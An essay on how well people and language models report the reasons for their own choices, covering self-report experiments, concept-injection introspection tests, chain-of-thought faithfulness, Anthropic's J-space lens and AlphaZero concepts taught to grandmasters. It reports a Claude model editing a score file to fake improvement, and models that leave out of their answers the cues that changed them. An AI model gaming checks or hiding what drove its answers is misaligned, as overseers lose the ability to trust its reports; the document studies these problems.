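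Mistakes about the causes of one's own judgements could hide discrimination in hiring. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly. Most of those who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. The students who disliked him said that his accent had lowered their opinion of him, but their opinion of him had changed how they heard the accent. A recruiter could make the same mistake, or could fail to notice that a candidate's accent had lowered their opinion of the candidate, and might sincerely report having weighed only "communication skills".

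### Opacity to oneself and to others

Opacity is relative to an agent, so a person's decisions can be opaque to herself, to other people, or to both. The shoppers didn't know that the order of the stockings affected what they chose, but the researchers did, at least for the group as a whole. In the study of homes, by contrast, people knew things about their own choices that observers couldn't work out from watching them.

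There is real evidence that people are opaque to themselves, but it doesn't show that they are generally as opaque as neural networks. When people deliberately weigh information that is in front of them, they can often say quite accurately how much each part mattered. They are less reliable about the method they used, and can be completely wrong about influences they didn't notice. A lender who compares figures in a file can therefore probably explain the decision more accurately than one who forms an impression of an applicant in an interview, where unnoticed influences are more likely.

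How opaque people are also depends on the level of detail. Morris and colleagues inferred the weight people gave each factor from their choices, so they couldn't have distinguished a person who works like program P from one who works like program Q. They doubt that people have access to finer details of how their minds carry out a choice. Self-reports about individual steps therefore can't replace the access that engineers have to a network. But people may know a good deal about how much each factor counted, and a fair comparison would ask AI systems to do the same task and report how much weight they gave each factor.

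Someone who has been refused a loan needs the decision to be clear to her, and the loan officer's self-knowledge helps only if the officer passes it on honestly. People in the study of homes had no reason to lie about how much they cared about kitchens. But Morris and colleagues point out that when people make choices about others, they may prefer not to know their own biases, or may know them and not want to disclose them.

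A bank could reduce this second kind of opacity without relying on its officers' honesty. It could fit weights to an officer's past decisions, as Morris and colleagues did, and compare them with the reasons she gave. If her fitted weight for an applicant's postcode was large and she had never mentioned postcodes, the bank would have grounds to investigate. But the model can only include what is in the files, so it can't assign a weight to applicants' accents if nobody recorded them.

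## How well language models report on themselves

Language models have done nearly the same task as the people who chose between homes. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, had two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, make choices between condos, loans, holidays and so on, and then state how much each attribute had counted. (Morris, who led the study of people, was one of the researchers.)

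Most people like large, bright homes, so a model that shares this preference could describe it correctly by guessing, without knowing anything about itself. To prevent this, the researchers gave the models new preferences at random. They invented 100 agents, each with one type of choice to make. For example, Macbeth bought condos and Thor bought refrigerators. For each agent they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) on 50 choices by each agent, without including the weights in the examples.

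Afterwards the models chose between new pairs of options, and Plunkett and colleagues fitted weights to these choices, much as Morris and colleagues had done for people. The fitted weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the models then had to report the weights they were using without stating a choice, so they couldn't infer their preferences from what they had chosen.

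The reported and fitted weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers put the same questions to the models without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. General knowledge of what people like therefore explains very little of the result.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report on themselves, using the correct weights for half of the agents. On the other half, the correlations rose further, to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also got better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not instilled, such as which cereal they expected Jean Valjean to like. The correlation for these preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

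### Why the scores are hard to compare with human ones

Plunkett and colleagues point out that the best human result is a correlation of about 0.80, and suggest that trained models are about as accurate as people. The comparison is less exact than it seems, partly because the two studies calculated their correlations differently. Morris and colleagues averaged a separate correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues calculated a single correlation across all 500 weights, five for each of 100 agents.

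This can make a large difference. Suppose two agents both have actual weights of 10, 20 and 30, and a model reports 10, 20 and 30 for one but 70, 80 and 90 for the other. Each set of reports correlates perfectly with the actual weights, but the pooled correlation is only 0.26. Pooling can also make reports look better than they are. If the actual weights are 10, 20 and 30 for one agent and 70, 80 and 90 for the other, and the model reports each set in reverse order, the correlation for each agent is −1 but the pooled correlation is 0.86.

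The preferences also differed, because people reported their own, which they may have known about for years, while the models reported arbitrary ones they had just acquired. Even the preferences that nobody had instilled were guesses about fictional characters. GPT-4o is also much less capable than the models available in late 2026.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) remove one of these differences in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, and averaged the correlations over characters. Early in training, the largest model's fitted weights already correlated with the instilled ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its fitted weights at only about 0.25. Later in training, the correlation for its choices had risen slightly, to 0.92, and the correlation for its reports had risen to 0.83,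 although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

| Who reported | Preferences | Attributes | Correlation | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes | Their own | 9 | 0.80 and 0.86 | Averaging over people |
| People choosing films | Their own | 9 | 0.57 | Averaging over people |
| GPT-4o | Instilled | 5 | 0.54, then 0.74 after training in self-report | Pooling all weights |
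| GPT-4o | Not instilled | 5 | 0.46, then 0.71 after training in self-report | Pooling all weights |
| Qwen3, largest model | Instilled | 5 | 0.25 early in training, 0.83 later | Averaging over characters |

The figure of 0.83 shows what is possible rather than what is typical, since Atkinson and colleagues picked the training settings partly because they led to accurate reports. The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about equally well but never learned to report their new preferences accurately. Two ended up with negative correlations, so their reports tended to reverse their actual preferences, and the researchers don't know why. A model can therefore choose well without being able to report accurately what its choices were based on. To find out whether models or people report more accurately, researchers would have to give both the same choices and score them in the same way.

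### Accurate reports and introspective ones

An accurate report need not come from introspection. Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test for it, and that fine-tuning the models to use the weights may also have taught them to state the weights. Their experiment also had no equivalent of the human observers who watched another person's choices. The untrained models couldn't report the weights, which is unsurprising because they had never seen the agents' choices.

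An older experiment did include observers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about what they would say in a given situation, such as what the second letter of their response would be. They then trained a different model, the observer, on the same facts about the first. On new tasks, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time, and more training data barely helped. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy compared with Llama's 36.6%.

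Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount" could silently arrive at "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would be a real advantage over an outside observer, but a limited one, because a model could predict that it would say "Fuji" without being able to explain why. Self-simulation would also explain why the models couldn't predict features of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story.

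The models also had no advantage in predicting how social pressure would affect their own answers. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, and GPT-4o was slightly more accurate about Llama, at 76.5%. A user deciding how far to trust a model would probably care more about these predictions than about predictions of the second letter of a word.

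Atkinson and colleagues use "introspection" only for reports that are both accurate and *grounded*, meaning that the process a report describes also caused the report. To look for grounding inside the network, they next trained pairs of small add-ons to the largest Qwen3 model, each pair on the choices of one new character. One add-on in each pair went with the early version of the model, which reported badly, and the other with the late version, which reported well. They then estimated how much each part of the add-on contributed to choosing and how much to reporting.

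If choices and reports have a common cause, the two patterns of contributions should be alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reporting depended most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The inaccurate models may have stored their preferences too late in the network for the parts that produce reports to use them. An experiment supports this, because a 40-layer model couldn't report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained every layer, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

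This is good evidence that some self-reports are more than lucky guesses, though so far only for simple preferences. The test can't settle individual cases, because the two groups' scores overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reports the right weights for reasons unrelated to its choices.

### Detecting an inserted concept

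Researchers can also test for grounding by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its reports change to match. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. To find the pattern for a concept such as dust, he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its activations, added the dust pattern in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

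A trial counted as a success only if the model first answered yes and then named the injected concept. The order matters because a model that has already written about dust could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. It never reported detecting a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply biasing it towards agreement.

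Even the successful reports probably contained confabulation. For example, the model described one injected pattern as "overly intense", which nothing in the experiment could confirm. When Lindsey injected random patterns with no known meaning, the model reported detecting a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and still named a subject for each.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that Lindsey's test can't distinguish introspection from a general sense that something is odd. In the original trials, a model's state was unusual exactly when someone had tampered with its activations, so a model could pass by detecting either the tampering or the oddness. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had matched Claude's results on the original test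 often described these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart.

Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they don't conclude that models are unable to introspect. They also object more generally that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large would detect many injections, and nobody would call this introspection. Claude also had to name the injected concept, which such a rule couldn't do. But Singh and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models detect that something is wrong without being able to identify what it is.

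Lindsey partly answered the worry about prompts with another experiment. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, and the model could often both name the concept and copy out the sentence correctly. More recent studies suggest different conclusions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked models to say where in a text a researcher had intervened, and found signs that they process information about their internal state before they answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes work in which models trained to detect injections did so very accurately, even for new concepts. However, the training may simply have given the models a detector, in which case the results don't show what they could do before.

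*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) presents an alternative to self-report, a separate system trained to read a model's activations. This system named injected concepts much more often than the model itself did. Self-reports may reveal things about a model that observing its behaviour does not, and still reveal less than reading its activations.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

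Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a ready-made explanation, and researchers have tested it much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people. They add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

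Often it doesn't. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, which *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned some kinds of cue only about 25% of the time. Later measurements separate the reasoning from the final answer that follows it, and the two turn out to be very different. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a search for keywords found acknowledgements of the cue in 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives figures for the three most extreme models:

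| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the cue | Answer acknowledges the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These models almost never mention in their answers a cue that they nearly always mention in their reasoning. This is closer to omission than to confabulation, since the models had stated the information a few paragraphs earlier.

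These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* scored the same material in two ways, and the overall rate was 69.7% with a language model as judge but 82.6% with a method based partly on keywords. For cues that invite a model to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. One likely reason is that a keyword search is bad at distinguishing a text that only mentions the professor's opinion from one that admits the opinion affected the answer.

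A mention also doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a study that used probes to show that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasons for it. Plunkett and colleagues note that these tests measure what models volunteer, not what they can report when asked, whereas Nisbett and Wilson did ask people for their reasons. A low rate of acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence that models know less about their reasons than people do, but it is a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as a complete explanation.

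### What a model is poised to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to identify which part of a model's activity the model can report. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool for this called the Jacobian lens.

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the list into a score for every word (or piece of a word) that the model could produce next. The lens connects the middle layers to these scores. It measures how much a very small change to one number in a middle layer changes each number in the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.

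In a single text, the rates depend on what that text happens to be about, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(layer, t), over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t

Here h(layer, t) is the list of numbers at position t in the chosen layer, and h(final, t′) is the list in the final layer at the same or a later position. To read an activation, one multiplies it by J and converts the result into word scores. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. The averaging is meant to pick out what a model could talk about if the subject came up, not just what it is about to say.

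Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check that the model was using this word, the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", and the answer changed to 6.

Only about 25 of these word patterns are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity these patterns account for, which makes up at most 10% of the variation in the activations. *J-Space* (2026), an article explaining the method, warns that this doesn't mean 10% of the units or of the information.

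The part of the model's activations inside the J-space is small, but it has most of the influence on what the model reports. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category such as sports and then named it. The researchers split each item's activation pattern into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. When they swapped one item for another using only the J-space part, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the remainder, at equal strength, had this effect in 5% of trials.

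The team also removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the model still wrote fluently, recognised sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. Its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summarising and writing rhymes than a much smaller, intact model.

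Another experiment shows the same division within a single fact. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in good Spanish.

The division isn't perfectly clean, because heavier removal can also damage fluent writing, as *J-Space* notes. The paper also reports that swapping one item for another, such as China for France, gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. The lens handles only concepts that fit into a single word or word piece. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, replicated some of the findings on an open model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global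 Workspace Paper*, he accepts that the lens has found something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after seeing the results.

If the findings hold up, they limit what any self-report can cover. A model can report "spider", but much of what it does never enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the model had to supply the word, it chose an adjective, but the lens showed no sign of the label "adjective". When they asked what part of speech came next, the label appeared while the model was still reading. Asking for an explanation can therefore change what the model represents, and a correct answer may describe something the model would not otherwise have represented in that form.

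The lens can also reveal what a model leaves out. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. While it typed the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation". An auditor could compare such readings with what the model later said it had done.

### The likeness to human conscious access

People can describe and reason about only a little of what goes on in their brains. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop a theory of why, and the Anthropic team based its experiments on it. According to the theory, specialised processes in the brain work mostly on their own and without awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "global workspace", from which all the other processes can use it.

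Dehaene and Naccache (2026), whom Anthropic invited to comment, call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research" in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They examine whether a machine can make selected information available for any task and whether it monitors itself. They think the J-space clearly makes information available in this way, since the model can use its contents for reports, reasoning and planning. They see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. For instance, the word "damn" tends to appear in the J-space after the model fails to suppress a thought it was told to avoid.

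They also expect the model's self-knowledge to have limits like those of people. In their view, human introspection is genuine but largely restricted to slow, step-by-step thinking, and people often make up an account of the rest, as in the experiments on choice blindness. They suspect the same of Claude, though they say the evidence is still thin. They mention earlier work in which a Claude model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little resemblance to the method it had used.

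Dehaene and Naccache also list several differences. In the brain, a stimulus that becomes conscious sets off a sudden burst of activity that sustains itself through loops between regions. A language model has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. Later analyses found that the J-space settles quickly on one reading of ambiguous evidence, but the neuroscientists want stronger proof of an all-or-nothing switch. People can hold three or four items in mind, while the J-space holds about 25 words. Many of those words belong to the same idea, so the number of separate ideas may be nearer six. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has a sense of a continuous self.

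They are judging a test of their own theory, which equates being conscious of something with having it in the workspace. People who reject the theory can accept the experiments without drawing any conclusion about consciousness. Anthropic says that its results don't show whether Claude feels anything, and Nanda says the paper hardly changed his mind on that. More narrowly, the comparison suggests that people and language models are both better at reporting the intermediate results of deliberate reasoning than the automatic processing around it.

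### Checking a machine's reasons and holding a person to hers

Even if people and models reported their reasons equally well, it would be much easier to find out when a model is wrong. Atkinson and colleagues asked for each self-report 24 times in separate conversations and averaged the answers. A loan officer asked the same question repeatedly would remember the first answer and try to be consistent with it. Researchers can also copy a model, replace one concept in the copy and see what changes, which Dehaene and Naccache describe as "a dream for neuroscientists". Singh and colleagues point out that psychologists have to infer how people monitor their own minds from carefully designed tests of behaviour.

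Engineers can also train a model to report more accurately, as Plunkett and colleagues did, but this requires examples in which someone already knows the true reasons. No such examples exist for the cases that matter most, such as a hidden bias that no one has thought of, so training helps with these only if it carries over from other cases. Plunkett and colleagues found that it did carry over to preferences that nobody had instilled, but they tested only choices between options with listed attributes.

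People have advantages of another kind. A listener has the same sort of mind as the loan officer, and so has some idea of which mistakes to expect from her. The officer is also under pressure to stick to the reasons she gives, as Peters argued. A language model that explains a refusal in one conversation normally carries nothing over to the next, since the conversation doesn't change its weights. It may follow a different rule in its next decision, and embarrassment won't deter it as it might a person.

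A bank that uses a language model can still be held accountable for the reasons the model gives. If the model's stated reason for refusing an applicant is that her income was too low, the bank can raise the income in a copy of her application, change nothing else and run the model again. If the model still refuses her, either the reason was false or something else in the application was enough for a refusal.

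## Do models use concepts that people lack?

A bank can test a stated reason such as low income by changing the income figure, but testing would be much harder if the model relied on a distinction that nobody has a word for. A *machine concept* is any distinction that a model represents and uses, whether or not people make the same one. If some machine concepts have no human counterpart, a completely faithful account of a model would include parts that people can't follow, however well it was written.

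In 2022, the computer scientist Been Kim drew a diagram of two overlapping circles, H for the concepts people have and M for the machine's. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reproduce it in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. The usual example of something in M but outside H is a move that the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Move 37 of the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the program had recognised a general pattern that people had never thought of, but nobody has worked out what it was.

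Ayonrinde and Jaburi further divide the concepts in M that are outside H. People could learn some of these with enough effort or a good enough explanation. Others might be *alien*, meaning that no explanation could make people understand them. Only alien concepts would make a faithful explanation permanently impossible for people to understand.

Models can develop familiar concepts without learning from people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and the concepts chess players use.

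Human concepts may match some parts of a network better than others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. The figures don't fully support this description, because they show only that these human concepts describe the deeper layers poorly, not what the layers represent instead or whether a chess player could learn it.

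### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts also comes from AlphaZero. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program without deciding beforehand what to look for, then tried to teach them to four of the world's top players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

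They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and assumed that each one corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find such directions, they used the way AlphaZero chooses a move. It explores many possible continuations and ends up with a line of play it prefers and others it rejects. If a concept is the reason for the preference, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for a list of numbers v that would

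minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … , such that v·z⁺ₜ is higher than v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations at step t of the preferred line and a rejected line, respectively. Minimising the sum forces most of the numbers in v to be zero, leaving only those needed to separate the two lines. If AlphaZero preferred a line because it avoided something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They chose positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The concepts they found were therefore likely to be ones the program had learned late in training.

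This procedure produces many useless directions, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI system. For each concept, they collected positions in which it explained AlphaZero's choice of move. The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero whose moves matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on examples of a concept improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

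The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran thousands of positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and worked out the main patterns of activation for each set. They then scored each concept:

novelty = error when rebuilding v from k human patterns − error when rebuilding v from k AlphaZero patterns

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns did better for every value of k they tried, which removed a further 27.1%. About 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

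The four grandmasters had all won world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each stage had about four puzzles per concept. The grandmasters received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

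| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour drew out a pawn move that weakened the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have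 lost. After studying this concept, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles, up from none, and described the thinking behind another of its puzzles as "not natural".

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the sample is small. They acknowledge that the solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players at this level do so anyway. A comparison group that learned from random positions would have helped to settle this, but only the AI students had one. The novelty score measures only what appears in human games, so people may have understood some of these ideas but rarely used them.

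Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that concepts outside H are alien. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, and the grandmasters were surprised by how AlphaZero combined them. The researchers admit that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. The players still learned something they could use, as the human-centred standard requires, but they learned it from examples rather than from a stated explanation.

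The study provides much less evidence about alien concepts because its method was unlikely to find any. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that a student could learn, and tested them on the people most likely to learn them. Five concepts brought no improvement, but with only four puzzles per concept, chance could easily explain that.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles, so they did not have to put the concepts into words. Hewitt and colleagues think that people need words most, and that researchers should invent them. Chess players talk about forks and pins because describing the arrangement of pieces each time would take too long. A word for a machine concept would be just as convenient, and people could combine it with ordinary language, as they do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

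Hewitt and colleagues also expect new words to help reduce a bias in research. When someone finds a part of a network that responds to positive and negative reviews and calls it the "sentiment neuron", readers assume that it tracks what they mean by sentiment. A new name would remind them that it may not. This is a sensible precaution even for concepts that look familiar, since Hewitt and colleagues expect most of those to differ from ours on close inspection.

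The researchers tested the idea on Gemma, an open language model from Google. A language model stores a list of numbers for every word in its vocabulary. They added an invented word with its own list and trained only those numbers, using prompts that contained the word and pairs of better and worse answers to show what it should mean. They left the rest of the model unchanged, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

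Two of the three invented words conveyed a human concept to the model. One stood for keeping to a requested length. When the researchers asked for long answers in ordinary English, Gemma never reached the required length, but with the new word it did so much more often. The other stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

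Only the remaining word was meant to convey a machine concept to people. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a word to stand for the high-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, they got an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, Gemma refused on the grounds that the recipe might be unsafe. The answers it scored lowest were often refusals. Answers to the two kinds of request averaged 3.8 and 3.2 respectively. The result is modest because the researchers compared the word with its negation and not with the ordinary word "good". But it gives people some information about what Gemma treats as a bad answer.

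A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), came closer to finding a concept that people don't have. The researchers trained an invented word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". The paper calls this a "machine-only synonym", meaning a word that affects the model in the same way as the invented word although people wouldn't expect it to. A person can learn that "lack" has this effect on Gemma without seeing why.

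Hewitt and colleagues answer several objections to inventing words. One is that existing words are enough, because a long description can express anything a new word can. They mostly accept this but reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to think with. If so, the existing vocabulary is inconvenient rather than inadequate, and their paper's title overstates the case. Other objectors would prefer a complete map of a network's circuits, or an exact account with no simplification. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm and still don't understand how the worm works.

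The most important objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve, just as language models that once struggled to write a coherent paragraph now write good poetry and code. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because a machine that surpasses people must be doing something they can't yet do. That is true, but the grandmasters' progress shows that people may soon learn to do it. A program could also surpass people by using the same concepts faster and more consistently.

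### The search for distinctions nobody can name

Pierucci and colleagues consider the more radical possibility that language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these *xeno-representations*. They imagine a feature that becomes active for a deceptive promise in a conversation, a musical cadence that avoids the expected ending, and a late branch in a computer program that changes its result. A person might say that all three overturn an expectation, but the feature might track something more exact that this description only roughly approximates.

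The example is invented, and Pierucci and colleagues don't claim to have found a real one. They compare the lack of examples to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. They think examples are missing because researchers have mostly looked for concepts they already had. Even with sparse autoencoders, researchers usually judge features by whether a person can give them a sensible name, so a feature nobody can name counts as a failure. This is a fair criticism, but it isn't evidence that the rest of the network uses concepts people lack.

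Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. Let Z be the set of all the internal states a network could be in. A distinction divides Z into the states that have some property and those that don't, so each subset of Z is a possible distinction. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so one could in principle put them all in a numbered list. But if Z is infinite, a theorem of Georg Cantor's shows that no such list can include all its subsets. Some distinctions must therefore have no finite description.

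A real network stores numbers with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states, N, and there are 2ᴺ possible distinctions between some of those states and the rest. Each distinction can be described, if only by listing the states it includes, but most of these descriptions would be far too long to use.

The argument is correct, but it shows very little about what models do. The number of ways to divide the 1,771,561 possible pairs of flats into two groups has more than half a million digits. Nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary, grouping pairs that have nothing in common. Program Q uses only one division, which can be described in a single line as whether the first flat's total is higher. The same reasoning would apply to a glass of water, since its molecules can also be in an enormous number of states.

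Pierucci and colleagues recognise this. They define a representation as something that tracks a regularity and takes part in the model's computation, and they leave it to experiments to find out which of the possible distinctions a trained model uses. A network's weights are a finite description of everything it computes, so a real network can't use any of the distinctions that, by Cantor's theorem, have no finite description. It remains open whether the distinctions it does use have descriptions short enough for people to grasp, and a counting argument can't settle that.

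### Identifying a representation before interpreting it

The more useful part of the proposal is a way to look for such distinctions. Pierucci and colleagues separate *identifying* a representation, which means being able to locate, detect and change it, from *interpreting* it, which means saying what it stands for. Researchers usually start from an interpretation and look for a matching part of the network, but Pierucci and colleagues propose identifying a representation first and interpreting it later.

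A candidate has to pass three tests. It must show up reliably across different prompts and sets of data. Changing it must change what the model does:

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here Y is a measurable outcome, Z is the candidate's value in the network, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. The outcome needn't make sense to anyone; for example, an intervention might make it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a". Finally, attempts to label the candidate must give weak or inconsistent results even though its behaviour is stable.

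A large enough change to any activation will disrupt a model, so experimenters would also have to make random changes of the same size and check that these have a different effect. A search through thousands of candidates and outcomes will produce some striking coincidences, so they should confirm each effect on new data, using a procedure they fixed in advance.

These precautions would show that a candidate is real and that the model uses it. The requirement about labels is weaker, because it can't distinguish a concept that people are unable to understand from one that nobody has thought of yet. Before the grandmasters studied their puzzles, AlphaZero's concepts might have passed all three tests. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian speakers have to choose between separate words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*), while English has one word for both. English speakers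 can learn the distinction in minutes. To show that a concept is alien and not just unfamiliar, someone would have to try to teach it and fail, and even then a better teacher might succeed.

### Explanatory Optimism and its support

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the opposing view as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for an intelligent system's behaviour if the system belongs to some class of "explanatory complexity". In the weak form, they can understand most of it. Under the principle, people can take as much time as they need and use notes, tools and good explanations.

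Mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak form of the principle. If most of what matters in a model were alien, researchers could measure it but never explain it to anyone. If the principle is true, people can eventually learn whatever machines discover.

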